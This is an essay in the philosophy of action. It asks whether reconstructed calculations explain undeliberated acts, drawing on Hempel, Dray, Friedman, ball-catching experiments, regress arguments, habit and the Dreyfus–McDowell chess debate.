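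Hempel still offers an explanation of undeliberated acts. He thinks Dray "has a point" in treating some of them as akin to deliberate ones, and he attributes the similarity to how people learn skills such as driving, which need conscious thought only at first. A practised driver often does what she would have chosen if she had thought about it properly. We can therefore explain a particular movement as the manifestation of a disposition acquired through training, without inventing a calculation for the moment of acting.

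This account fits the driver well, because he once had to think about how to steer round things and now does it automatically. It also fits Marta to some extent. She may have spent her first years in the trade carefully comparing skies and brushwork, until she began to spot bargains at a glance. The account explains why an instant act can resemble a considered one, and we could check it by finding out how Marta was trained and what else she has bought.

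But some snap decisions do not draw on any such training. Suppose Ruth is at dinner with friends who are planning a surprise party for one of the guests. Her husband forgets that it is a secret and starts to ask what time they should arrive. Ruth deliberately knocks over her wine glass to interrupt him. She has never done this before, so she never went through a stage of learning to do it slowly and with deliberation.

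Hempel might say that Ruth was exercising a more general disposition to do what serves her aims. That is surely true, but it takes us back to Schema R and the question of which beliefs and aims count. For deliberate decisions, he counted those the agent consciously considered. Ruth considered none, so he would need another way to pick out the ones that mattered, such as her belief that the noise would stop her husband talking. He does not give one for cases like hers.

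Hempel does extend the dispositional approach to unconscious motives, because attributing such a motive to an agent also means attributing broadly dispositional characteristics to them. But he warns that such explanations often explain less than they seem to. In September, Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" on a page of notes. He was short of patients and was expecting one on 20 October, so he took the slip to express a wish that the month were already over. Even if we accept Freud's theory of slips, Hempel says, we can conclude only that any slip Freud made would express the wish in some way, not that he would write that date in that place. Hempel calls this a partial explanation. Ruth's general wish to keep secrets also gives only a partial explanation of what she did. It would lead us to expect her to do something, but she could have coughed or kicked her husband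 under the table instead.

### The point of an act

Dray had discussed dispositions in 1957, in reply to Patrick Gardiner, a philosopher of history who followed Ryle. One of Gardiner's examples is "John hit you with a hammer because he is bad-tempered". Gardiner thinks this explanation fits the blow into the pattern of John's normal behaviour, and that explanations by desires, intentions and plans also fit an action into a pattern.

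Dray grants that we explain things this way. He agrees that Disraeli may have attacked Peel in 1846 because he was ambitious, but notes that nobody could have deduced the attack from Disraeli's ambition and the political situation. He also notes that such explanations can become trivial. The historian Lord Elton explained events in revolutionary France by saying that centralisation was in the blood of Frenchmen. Crawford, another historian, retorted that this amounted to saying that the French preferred centralised administration because they habitually preferred it.

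Dray's main complaint applies even to informative explanations that cite a disposition. Such an explanation shows that the act was the sort of thing to expect from this person, but the *point* of the act "tends to drop out of sight". He calls "disposition" a spectator's word. If you ask Ruth why she knocked over the glass and she names the disposition she was exercising, she has not told you what you wanted to know.

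Dray uses the historical case of Oliver Cromwell, who suddenly sided with the extremists in his party in 1647 and again in 1648. I. D. Jones explains this by describing how Cromwell generally behaved. Cromwell took his ideas from other people and would wait in agonies of indecision for "Providences", events in which he saw the hand of God, and then act on impulse. After reading this we are no longer surprised that Cromwell changed sides so abruptly, but we still do not know what he hoped to achieve.

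The complaint is persuasive about bad temper and impulsiveness, but less so about the dispositions in Schema R, because Hempel has to include the agent's beliefs and aims in the description of the situation. If we learn that Bismarck wanted France to declare war, believed the edited telegram would provoke it, and tended to do what served his aims, we can see what the editing was for.

Dray would answer that the last of these three facts does nothing to help us see it. He allows that beliefs may be dispositions, and that we often work out what people believe from what they tend to do. But he denies that mentioning beliefs makes an explanation dispositional in form. We grasp the point of the editing from how it was supposed to bring about what Bismarck wanted, and we would grasp it equally well if he had usually acted on whims.

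He seems to be right about this, but seeing the point of an act does not tell us that the agent did it for that reason. We can see the point of getting off the train to go home, but the man on the train got off to greet his friend. A claim about what moved him needs some further basis, and Dray has no objection to finding it in a disposition. Ryle and Gardiner argued that motives cannot be causes because they are not events. Dray thinks that standing conditions can be causes too, and cites a historian who lists Charles II's resentment of Parliament among the causes of his abandoning his minister Clarendon. Hempel also treats dispositional explanations as causal. If an official is venal and somebody offers him a large bribe, the offer leads to his treason much as the stone leads to the broken window. Dray and Hempel therefore agree that a lasting state of the agent can help to produce his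 action, even when he is not thinking about it.

### Describing a disposition by a calculation

Once Hempel allows a disposition to respond to beliefs and aims, he has to describe it. The driver's disposition might be to steer into the next lane if he wants to avoid hitting people, sees someone ahead too close to stop for, and sees that the lane is empty. These conditions are the premises of the reconstructed calculation, and steering into the lane is its conclusion. Brittleness differs because we can say when a pane will break without supposing that the pane has a purpose that breaking would serve.

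We also need the calculation to use Schema R. The schema's third line is that any rational agent will do X in situation C, but nobody has a list of situations with the corresponding acts. To find out what a rational agent would do in Ruth's place, we have to work out what would serve her purpose, given what she wants and believes. This is the calculation that Dray asks the historian to construct. Hempel can fairly say that we need not approve of the result. Psychologists' ideals of intelligence may influence how they design an intelligence test, but once they have fixed the scoring rules, they can apply them whatever anyone thinks of those ideals. An explainer could likewise use a fixed standard of rationality to predict what people do without recommending it, but would still be working through a calculation that the agent may never have made.

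Hempel describes an experiment in which this happens. Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel (1957) asked people to make a series of choices between two gambles. In each gamble the person would win or lose a small sum, depending on something like the roll of a die with unusual markings. The researchers' hypothesis was that people choose the gamble with the higher expected utility, which for a gamble with two outcomes is

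EU = *p* × *u*(gain) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(loss).

Here *p* is the person's subjective probability of winning, and *u* is the value that the person attaches to an outcome. The subjective probability may differ from the real one, even when the person knows the real one. The researchers measure both *p* and *u* from the person's choices.

Suppose the real chance of winning is 0.5, gamble A pays 10 cents or loses 8, and gamble B pays 4 or loses 3. If we measure utility in cents, A has an expected utility of 1 and B of 0.5, so A is better. Now suppose someone chooses as if the chance were 0.4. For her, A has an expected utility of −0.8 and B of −0.2, so she chooses B. She could not tell us that she was using 0.4, and she never did the multiplication.

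According to Hempel, the results agreed quite well with the hypothesis. People acted "as if they were trying to maximize expected utilities", although they did not know the figures and so could not have taken them into account. He treats this as a promising empirical theory of choice and does not call the calculation fictitious, even though the people whose choices it helps to explain never performed it.

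He could point out that these people, unlike Marta, had time to think, and that the researchers tested the theory on a series of choices, whereas a historian may have only one act to go on. The first difference helps him little, since the extra time did not make anyone aware of the subjective probabilities. The second is important, but it concerns how much evidence we have that the calculation describes the person correctly. It does not show that a calculation must take place before it can help explain an action.

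Dray can therefore reject the second premise of the fiction objection, that a rational explanation cites the calculation as what accounts for the act. The driver saw the child and the empty lane and was disposed to respond to them in a certain way, and this is what accounts for the swerve. The calculation spells out how the driver was disposed to respond. Dray said that we explain an act by "eliciting" a calculation, and it is reasonable to think that what we elicit is a description of this disposition.

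If the calculation describes a disposition, he would have to accept that its fit with a single act is weak evidence for it, because a disposition also has implications for what the agent would do in other situations. Suppose the driver would have swerved in the same way for a large cardboard box. Then a calculation about saving a child's life fits what he did but misdescribes what he was responding to. To find this out, we would have to know how he reacts to boxes. We may be able to test a living driver, but we cannot test Louis XIV. Even an accurate description of the disposition would not show why the agent acted, because people do not always exercise a disposition when the occasion arises. The man on the train, for example, was certainly disposed to get off at his own station, but that was not why he got off.

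## Whether the reconstruction can tell a deliberate act from a snap decision

Colonel Harding is holding the west bank of a river until reinforcements arrive in the morning. At four in the afternoon, a scout radios that enemy tanks will reach the bridge at six. All of Harding's troops are back on the west bank, and her engineers have laid explosives under the bridge. She spreads out a map, sends for her artillery officer, thinks for an hour, and then orders the engineers to blow up the bridge. Colonel Pike is in exactly the same position at another bridge downstream. He gets the same message at four and gives the same order as soon as the scout stops talking.

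Pike has not panicked. He would have waited if one of his patrols had still been on the far bank, and he would have left the bridge alone if the scout had seen refugees instead of tanks. He and Harding destroy their bridges for the same reasons, and a historian could explain either order by the same calculation:

1. The colonel wants to keep the enemy off the west bank until morning.
2. Enemy tanks will reach the bridge at six.
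3. The tanks cannot cross the river anywhere else before morning.
4. If the engineers blow up the bridge, the tanks will be stuck on the east bank.
5. So the thing to do is to blow up the bridge.

A longer calculation would not distinguish the colonels any better. Harding considered defending the bridge with her guns but rejected the idea because she had only forty shells. Pike also knew he had forty shells, and he would have thought of them if he had spent an hour on the question. Dray allows the calculation an agent would have made with more time, so the shells can go into Pike's calculation as well as Harding's.

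The differences between the colonels matter to someone who asks other questions about the orders:

| What differs | Harding | Pike | A question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | She thought of defending the bridge and rejected the idea. | He thought only of blowing it up. | Why did the colonel not defend the bridge? |
| Time taken | An hour | A second or two | Why could a farmer still drive across at half past four? |
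| Effect of interruption | A long telephone call at a quarter past four would have delayed the order. | The same call would have come after the order. | Why did a call from headquarters hold things up? |
| Openness to new information | News at half past four that the reinforcements needed the bridge would have saved it. | The same news would have come too late. | Why did the news make no difference? |

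Pike took account of what the scout told him and would have acted differently on a different message, so the last row does not mean that he was less responsive to the facts. But he stopped taking things into account a second after hearing the scout, whereas Harding went on for an hour.

### The point of an act and how it came about

Dray could reply that none of this is a fault in rational explanation. The historian's calculation shows the purpose of blowing up the bridge, which was to keep the tanks on the other side. How the colonel came to give the order is a separate question, just as how a lighthouse was built is a separate question from what it is for.

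This is a good reply to someone who wants to know the point of the order. But Dray cannot entirely separate that question from how the order came about, because he also holds that an explanation must give the considerations that "convinced" the agent to act. A consideration that convinced Pike must have had some effect on him. So if we say the point of his order was to stop the tanks, we are already saying something about how he came to give it, though not whether he weighed the tanks against anything else.

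How a decision came about can also affect which reasons explain it. Suppose each colonel had had four hundred shells instead of forty. Harding, who considered defending her bridge, would have defended it. Pike would still have blown his up, because defending it did not occur to him. So although they had the same reasons for destroying a bridge instead of leaving it for the tanks, the shortage of shells helps to explain why Harding destroyed hers instead of defending it, but not why Pike did.

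Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes a case where it is hard to say even how the act was meant to work. We notice the last bus is about to leave, start running, and miss it by a wide margin. We might have been running to reach the bus before it left, or because the driver might see us and wait. We may have had one of these in mind, but Butterfill thinks it more likely that we felt only dismay at the thought of missing it. Our purpose was to catch the bus, and two different calculations lead from that purpose to running.

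Butterfill uses such cases to distinguish acts that occur because they are in fact reasonable from acts that occur partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. An agent who acts in the second way need not be consciously thinking about his reasons, but he could explain himself without piecing the story together as an observer would. This distinction differs from the one between snap decisions and deliberate acts. If Pike knew why he was giving the order, then on this view he acted for reasons just as Harding did, although he never stopped to think. But a prompt answer from Pike would not prove that he had known at the time, because people can also quickly give reasons that did not motivate them.

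At the end of his discussion of dispositions, Dray writes that in one sense an action is "only explained when it is seen in a context of rational deliberation". If he meant the agent's deliberation, Pike's order would have no such explanation, which would contradict what Dray says about people who see what to do in a flash. He must mean that the explainer looks at the act as someone deciding what to do would. That is a sensible way to find the point of an act, but historians who have only a calculation that fits the act can't write that Pike concluded he should blow up the bridge, or that he rejected defending it. They can write that he blew it up to stop the tanks.

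### Cromwell's impulses

Dray accepts I. D. Jones's view that Cromwell's habits of mind explain his sudden changes of side, and calls these decisions "impulsive, inadequately reasoned". Yet he thinks that someone who sees what to do in a flash can have a perfectly good calculation. He does not say how to tell a flash of insight from an impulse.

Speed of decision cannot be the test, since Cromwell's agonies of indecision lasted far longer than Pike's second or two. A historian can also construct a calculation for Cromwell. Jones writes that he "read the omens like a Roman Consul", and if he took some event as a sign from God that he should join the extremists, then joining them was, from his point of view, the thing to do. Dray thinks that historians should look for odd beliefs before they give up on a rational explanation, and in Cromwell's case such beliefs are easy to find.

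Perhaps Dray thinks that Cromwell's reasoning was too poor to count. He mentions the historian S. R. Gardiner, who explained the fatal policy of Charles I by "a love of order, combined with sheer ignorance of mankind". Dray suggests that the king behaved so stupidly that Gardiner may have settled for showing that the policy was characteristic of him. But Dray allowed Louis XIV's mistaken belief about England into a rational explanation, so he can hardly exclude Charles's mistaken beliefs about his subjects.

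Jones writes that Cromwell's character explains his "sudden adoption of the extremists". It explains why the adoption was sudden, but not why he joined the extremists instead of their opponents. We could say the same about Pike. If he always makes up his mind at once, that explains why he did not wait until five o'clock, and the tanks explain why he blew up the bridge. The two explanations are compatible because they explain different things.

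Dray comes close to this when he says that historians often mention an agent's disposition in order to "head off" a reader who is about to ask for the agent's reasons. But on this reading he has distinguished questions about a decision rather than two kinds of decision.

There is probably a real difference between insight and impulse, but it lies in how the agent would have responded if things had been different. A third officer might panic at the word "tanks" and order his engineers to blow up the bridge. He would have given the same order even with a patrol on the far bank. But he has no patrol there, so his order is as sensible as Pike's, and the same calculation fits it.

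### Playing as if one knew the formulas

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman suggested that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the complicated formulas for the best direction of each shot, can judge the angles accurately by eye, and can calculate very quickly. Friedman did not believe that billiard players do any of this. He thought we can trust the predictions because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

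Such a player may say that he "just figures out" his shots and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. Friedman thought this answer did not test the hypothesis, and that businessmen's answers did not either. An economist can predict what a firm will do by supposing that it knows its costs and the demand for its products and solves the equations for maximum expected returns, even though the businessman may say that he simply prices at average cost. Friedman argued that firms that don't behave roughly as the equations require will tend to lose money and disappear.

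The calculation may therefore fit the surviving firms even if nobody in them was responding to the considerations it contains. A firm might have set the right price by habit or luck. Pike, by contrast, was at least responding to the tanks.

Another of Friedman's examples involves no agent. The leaves on a tree grow roughly as if each leaf wanted as much sunlight as it could get, knew the laws that determine how much light reaches each position, and could move instantly to any free place. They are denser on the south side, for example, unless something shades it. Dray claimed only that every purposive act has a calculation. The growth of leaves has one too, though it is not an act, so a historian who finds a calculation that fits has not even established that anyone was pursuing a purpose.

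Friedman was content to ignore the process because he wanted predictions, but predictions can also help us find out about the process. If someone shaded half the tree on a summer morning, leaves that could move freely would be on the sunny side by lunchtime. Real leaves would stay put, and at most the tree would grow differently over the following weeks.

We could test the billiard player in a similar way by secretly fitting the table with bouncier cushions. If he worked from formulas, he could measure the new bounce, change one number and play as well as before. If he relied on years of practice, he would probably keep missing until he had practised more. Nobody could tell the two kinds of player apart on an ordinary table, because both play superbly there.

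### Running to catch a ball

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on people catching balls. A ball that leaves the bat with speed *v* at an angle *θ* to the ground stays in the air for a time *T* and lands at a distance *R*. If we ignore air resistance,

*T* = 2*v* sin *θ* / *g* and *R* = *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder who is standing *D* metres away could estimate *v* and *θ*, work out *R*, and run *R* − *D* metres. If he gets there within *T* seconds, he can catch the ball.

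But air resistance makes a great difference. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) gives the example of a ball that leaves at 24 metres per second and 45 degrees, towards a fielder 45 metres away. The formula predicts that it will travel about 59 metres, so the fielder should run back 14 metres. But the air slows the ball so much that it lands where he is standing. A fielder would therefore also have to allow for air resistance, and he can estimate these quantities only crudely. Yet in the paper's experiment, fielders had set off in the right direction within 840 milliseconds on 74% of catches.

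There is a way to catch the ball without knowing where it will land. Let *α* be the angle at which the fielder has to look up to see the ball. The tangent of *α* is the height of the ball above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. In 1968 Chapman showed what happens to this tangent if the fielder stands at the landing place and there is no air resistance. Suppose that the ball approaches at a horizontal speed *u*. After *t* seconds its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), ignoring the height of the fielder's eyes, and its distance from him is *u*(*T* − *t*). Dividing one by the other gives

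tan *α* = *gt* / 2*u*,

so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If he is standing anywhere else, it does not. For a ball that travels 45 metres in three seconds, the tangent would be:

| Where the ball will land | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres in front of the fielder | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| At the fielder | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 5 metres behind the fielder | 0.39 | 0.98 |

In the top row the tangent rises by more in the first second than in the next, and in the bottom row it rises by less. So the fielder can follow the rule of running forwards if the rise is slowing down and backwards if it is speeding up, and continually adjusting his speed so that the tangent rises steadily.

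Dienes and McLeod (1993), in *How to Catch a Cricket Ball*, showed that a fielder who follows the rule will generally intercept the ball however strong the air resistance is. If the tangent rises steadily, it is positive and finite when the ball comes down. The tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, so as the height nears zero, the distance must near zero too, and the fielder is where the ball is.

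Fielders can catch the ball by working out where it will land or by following the rule, but they should run differently in each case. A fielder who has worked out the landing place can run there and wait. One who follows the rule does not know where the ball will land and gets there at the same moment as the ball, so he will run more slowly if it stays in the air longer.

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a professional cricketer. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about fifty balls straight towards each catcher at varying speeds, so that he had to run forwards or backwards. The fielders were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to go. The researchers calculated how the tangent had changed during 42 of the successful catches. Its acceleration differed reliably from zero in only three of them.

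They then sent some balls up at 64 degrees instead of 45. These landed in about the same place but took about four seconds to get there instead of three. In the catches McLeod and Dienes report, the fielder ran more slowly and still arrived at the same time as the ball, rather than using the extra second to get into position. In one miss, the fielder had started running back too slowly. The tangent kept accelerating, and he kept speeding up until the ball passed over his head.

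This is good evidence that the fielders did not run to a known spot and wait for the ball. It is weaker evidence that they had no idea where it would land, because a fielder could know and still choose to arrive just in time. McLeod and Dienes think this would be pointlessly risky, but they concede that they did not test what the fielders knew.

Fink, Foo and Warren later used virtual reality to test the theories in situations that never occur on a real field. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009), they note that the theories predict similar running paths for ordinary balls, so they altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), the subjects were eight baseball and four softball players from university teams, who wore headsets and ran about in a room forty feet square. A player who had picked a landing place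 from the early part of the flight would keep heading for it, whereas one who followed the tangent would change speed when the ball changed course. The results favoured the tangent rule over both trajectory prediction and a rival rule on which fielders keep the ball's image moving in a straight line. The researchers concluded that players catch the ball "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2010).

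Not everyone agrees. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose that people do predict, and that they keep revising the prediction as they run. In their model, a person who knows the real diameter *s* of the ball first estimates the remaining flight time as

*T* = 2*s* × (rate at which the angle of the ball rises) / (*g* × angle the ball takes up in view).

This estimate depends on gravity, so the researchers raised or lowered gravity by 10% in a virtual world. They did the same with the size of the ball, and had twelve volunteers run to balls that came down three metres from where the volunteers started. If gravity is 10% weaker than on Earth, someone who assumes the usual value will expect a ball that flies for 3.5 seconds to come down after 3.15. Someone who only watches the tangent doesn't use a value for gravity, and so has no reason to make this mistake.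 Eleven volunteers gave usable data, and their running paths and timing fitted the predictive model well.

Fink and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the view that fielders choose a landing place early and stick to it, but much weaker evidence against the view that they continually revise their predictions. Aguado and López-Moliner hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight and asked people to press a button when they thought it had landed, which may have encouraged them to predict. But this cannot fully explain their findings, because they analysed the paths people took before the ball disappeared.

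People may also catch fly balls in different ways on different occasions. According to Inside Science, Willie Mays turned his back on a fly ball in the 1954 World Series, ran to the edge of the field and caught it. He could not have been adjusting his speed to the angle of the ball while he was looking away. Warren, one of the researchers on the 2009 study, says the catch is famous because people don't usually catch balls this way.

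Even a single catch may involve more than one process. McLeod, Reed and Dienes say that fielders use one strategy to get within reach of the ball and another to move their hands to it. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that people do not seem to rely on the tangent rule when they judge whether they could reach a ball.

The tangent rule raises the same problem as the trajectory calculation. Few fielders have ever thought about the acceleration of a tangent, and McLeod and Dienes say that their data do not show how the nervous system keeps that acceleration at zero. A fielder could run in exactly the same way without computing a tangent, by slowing the angle's rise by the right amount as the angle got larger. The experiments rule out some processes, but several that fit the rule remain.

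### Looking for evidence of the process

The researchers could not have learned much by counting catches, because every theory predicts that good fielders catch the ball. They had to look at how the fielders ran and what they did when the ball moved strangely. Likewise, a historian who wants to know whether a colonel deliberated has to look at what happened before the order, because the order itself is little evidence either way.

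Suppose a historian finds an order to blow up a bridge, but doesn't know whether the colonel who gave it was more like Harding or Pike. A calculation that fits the order doesn't change the odds, since it would fit either way. But then he finds an entry in the headquarters log showing that, before giving the order, the colonel asked how many shells were left. If colonels ask this six times in ten when they deliberate and one time in twenty when they decide at once, the entry multiplies the odds that he deliberated by twelve. These figures are invented, but the historian needs evidence of this kind, which is much more common with one process than with the other.

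Mistakes can help in the same way. If the colonel blew up the bridge with all his spare fuel on the far side, although he had known it was there, he probably did not spend an hour thinking about the bridge first. But he may have, since people who think for an hour also forget things.

The historian should also look at the log for the day before. Pike may have sat up half the night thinking about what to do if tanks came, and decided to destroy the bridge. His order at four o'clock would then have carried out a plan he had already made, and anyone who looked only at the time since the scout's message would mistake it for a snap decision.

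Harding's log could be misleading too. She may have made up her mind the moment she heard about the tanks, then spent an hour with the map and the artillery officer looking for reasons to support it, and the entries would be the same. To find out, we would need to know whether anything she learned during that hour could have changed her mind. The historian can't rerun the afternoon with four hundred shells, but can look at other occasions when she asked her officers for advice and see whether she ever took it.

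## Why acting for a reason cannot always require deliberation

Before Colonel Harding ordered her engineers to blow up the bridge, she asked her artillery officer how many shells were left. She had a good reason to ask, since she could not defend the bridge without shells, but she did not deliberate about whether to ask. If Colonel Pike did not give his order for a reason because he did not deliberate, then Harding did not ask her question for a reason either. The same goes for most of what she did during her hour of thought.

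Philosophers have developed this point into regress arguments. If acting well, or acting for a reason, always required earlier thinking, that thinking would require still earlier thinking, without end.

### Thinking before thinking

Gilbert Ryle gave one such argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the book in which he also discussed dispositions. He was attacking the view that people who act intelligently always do two things, first working out what to do and then doing it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

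1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first think about what to do, and think about it intelligently.
2. Thinking about what to do is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before people can think intelligently about what to do, they must think intelligently about how to think about it.
4. That thinking needs earlier thinking too, and so on without end.
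5. Nobody can get through an endless series of thoughts before acting.
6. So if the supposition were true, nobody would ever act intelligently.

Since people do act intelligently, Ryle rejects the supposition.

Ryle's opponent could reply that only outward acts need earlier thinking, and that thinking itself needs none. This stops the regress, but if Harding can think well without planning her thoughts, it is hard to see why she would have to plan a question to ask a sensible one. Ryle also has a second argument, which this reply does not answer. Any rule that Harding thinks of will be general, so she must still see that it applies to this bridge on this afternoon. If she needs another rule to see that, she must also see that the other rule applies.

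Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012), argue about reasons instead of intelligence. The difference is important because people also do stupid things for reasons. In its simplest form, their argument is:

1. Suppose that people do something for a reason only if they first deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Deliberating is a voluntary activity.
3. People perform voluntary activities for reasons.
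4. So before people can deliberate about what to do, they must deliberate about whether to deliberate about it.
5. That deliberation is voluntary too, so they must deliberate about it first, and so on without end.
6. So if the supposition were true, nobody would ever do anything for a reason.

The second step seems right about Harding, who could have put off thinking about the bridge or given up after ten minutes. The third is easier to doubt, because people sometimes start thinking about something idly, for no reason, and the regress would stop at a case like that. But Harding started thinking because tanks were coming, so we could stop the regress in her case only by denying that this was her reason.

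Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that some processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary must enable us to think and act for reasons. They believe we depend on these processes all the time, even when we deliberate. Deliberation is valuable in difficult situations, but we can deliberate only by using abilities we already have.

They also think a regress arises if we say people act for a reason because of deliberation they could have carried out but did not. This matters for Dray, who appeals to the calculation an agent would have made with more time. Suppose Pike counts as having acted for a reason only because he would have deliberated in a certain way if he had had an hour. In that imaginary hour he would have done various things for reasons, such as counting his shells. If he would have done those things for reasons only because of what he would have thought in another imaginary hour,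 we need a third hour to account for the second. Imaginary hours take up no time, so the regress does not prevent Pike from giving his order, but we still have not said what it is for him to respond to a reason. Dray can avoid the problem by using the calculation only to describe what Pike was responding to, without claiming that Pike responded because he could have made it.

One could keep the requirement by defining deliberation more broadly. Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, describes a range from immediately believing that an option is best to constructing complex options and estimating the probability and desirability of their consequences. If forming a belief is enough for deliberation, the regress need not start, because a belief can come to someone who has not decided to deliberate. Pike would then have deliberated, since no one disputes that he thought he should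 blow up the bridge. But the over-intellectualisation objection concerns the conscious weighing of considerations, and Pike did none.

According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard instead holds that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises a consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her to act. The abstract notes that this requirement also seems to lead to a vicious regress, and that Korsgaard is aware of the worry. Whether there is a regress may depend on what recognition involves. If Pike had to do something to recognise the tanks as a reason, we can ask what his reason was for doing that, but the question may not arise if he simply saw them as one.

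The regress arguments therefore establish that if people ever act for reasons, they sometimes do so without deliberating. This undermines Hempel's inference that if an agent went through no argument, considerations played no part in her decision. However, it does not settle which undeliberated acts people perform for reasons. Someone could accept both arguments and still insist that Pike's order was a mere impulse, and that the only undeliberated acts people perform for reasons are steps in deliberation, such as Harding's asking about the shells. The arguments do not rule out this view, though it would be odd, since asking a question and giving an order are such similar acts.

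They are even less help in deciding what somebody's reason was. When Marta, the picture dealer, raised her hand at the auction, she may have been responding to the painting's sky or to its frame. Both answers are compatible with everything Ryle, Arpaly and Schroeder say, so we need to know more about Marta to choose between them.

### Habit

Most of the things people do each day without deliberating are ordinary, such as reaching for a light switch or turning left at the end of the road on the way to work. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, describes such habitual acts as repeated, automatic and responsible. By "automatic" he means that the agent does them without deliberating or trying to, and by "responsible" that they are under the agent's control.

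Pollard thinks a habitual act is something the agent does, though it is repeated and automatic like a reflex, because the agent can override a habit, either for a good reason or on a whim. If he drives off the ferry at Calais and keeps driving on the left, he cannot excuse himself by saying that it is his habit. But nobody would blame him if his leg jerked when a doctor tapped his knee, because he can't stop the jerk.

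The power to intervene cannot be quite enough to make something our act, because we can hold our breath, yet we don't usually think of each breath as an act of ours. Part of the difference may be that the driver learned to keep left and, knowing the ferry was going to France, could have prepared himself to drive on the right. We expect people to look after their habits in a way that we don't expect them to look after their breathing.

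Pollard agrees that an automatic act can be the agent's own, but he denies that it must therefore be done for a reason. He thinks philosophers influenced by Davidson have confused rational actions with actions done for reasons, because they took deliberate action as their only model. He argues that many habitual acts are rational even though the agent does not do them for reasons. If he is right, a historian could correctly show that a habitual act was the sensible thing to do, and still be wrong to offer the considerations that made it sensible as the agent's reasons.

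In one of Pollard's examples, he keeps his keys on a hook and reaches for them on his way out, even when they are not there. On an ordinary morning, we could say that he reached for the hook out of habit or to get his keys. These explanations seem compatible, since his habit explains how he could do it while thinking about the day ahead, and his need for the keys explains his purpose.

Now suppose that he is going out with his partner, who is standing in front of him with the keys in her hand, and he reaches for the hook anyway. He doesn't need to get the keys from the hook and knows they aren't there, so only the habit can explain his reaching. Whether his need for the keys explains his reaching on other mornings depends on how the habit works. If he reaches for the hook whenever he leaves the house, even when he has no use for the keys, then his need for them explains how he acquired the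 habit, but not why he reached on a particular morning. But if he normally leaves the hook alone when someone else has the keys, and was half asleep this time, then the habit is how he usually responds to needing his keys, and the two are rival explanations only when the habit misfires.

Cases often fall between these. An English driver keeps left because everyone else does, but he may not respond to this reason at every moment. When he arrives in Calais, he may start out on the left from habit, though he will probably soon notice the other cars and move over. If England changed its rule, he would change his habit within weeks. Pollard could therefore be right that the driver does not keep left for a reason each time he turns the wheel. Even so, an explanation that mentions the other drivers tells us something true about why he drives as he does.

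### Lightning chess

In lightning chess, each player has one minute for the whole game, or a second and a half per move if the game lasts forty moves. Masters still play good moves at this speed, and the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell disagreed about whether the masters make those moves for reasons.

Dreyfus thinks that beginners need rules and reasons, and that experts leave them behind. He compares this to a learner eventually taking the training wheels off a bicycle, a comparison Masís (2019) discusses in *Battle of Myths*. An absorbed expert responds directly to the situation, as our hand takes the shape of a door handle when we leave a room. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls hearing a grandmaster say that, when extremely short of time, he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he can take in the position. Dreyfus compares him to Homer's heroes, whose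 arms shoot out to the food in front of them. He thinks neither the grandmaster nor the heroes act for a reason, though their movements are not mere reflexes.

Dreyfus denies only that the agent's reasons extend to the individual moves. He agrees that somebody plans and begins the larger activity, so the grandmaster may well have had reasons for playing chess that afternoon. He also says that the movements are the agent's own because the agent can break them off, which is close to what Pollard says about habits.

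According to Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, McDowell thinks that in adult human beings the capacity for concepts and reasons is at work even in unreflective action. He does not mean that chess masters reason things out before they move. A review of *Mind, Reason and Being-in-the-World*, a collection of essays on the dispute edited by Joseph Schear, reports his view that a master absorbed in a game still knows what he is doing and can give his reason for a particular move if asked. McDowell says something similar about Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who developed trouble with his throwing. When Knoblauch was playing well, he did not attend to his throws, but he knew that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out.

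Dreyfus objects that people can have a capacity without using it, just as people who can speak French aren't speaking it when they are asleep. He agrees that a master can step back and consider reasons, but he sees no argument that this ability is at work when she isn't doing so.

If the master's later explanation is supposed to supply the argument, it would go like this:

1. The master made her move at once, without deliberating.
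2. When someone asks her afterwards, she can give a reason for it.
3. So that reason was already at work when she moved.

Suppose that Irina, a chess master, moves her knight in a lightning game and explains afterwards that the move attacked a rook. At the next table, a beginner in the same position makes the same move because he likes knights. After a glance at his board, Irina can give the same reason for his move, although he never noticed the rook. She can do this because she understands chess, and she would understand it whatever had made her move her knight. Her ability to explain her own move therefore does not show that the rook was her reason for making it.

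McDowell could reply that Irina has to look at the beginner's board, whereas she knows without looking why she made her own move. This difference is real but not decisive, because Irina remembers the position in her own game, and a master may need only an instant to see the point of a move in a remembered position. Suppose she was playing the ninth move of an opening she had learned by heart years earlier. If someone asked what the move was for, she could mention the rook just as promptly, even though she had played the move from memory.

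The step from the second line to the third is safer when the reason is very general. Irina certainly knew that she was trying to win, and Knoblauch knew he was trying to get the runner out. But the reviewer of the essays points out that such facts do not explain why an expert did a particular thing at a particular moment. Irina had dozens of legal moves, and she was trying to win whichever she chose. The reviewer adds that experts can be wrong about more detailed matters. Many cricket batsmen believed that they kept their eye on the ball, and had a strong experience of doing so, until researchers found that they did not.

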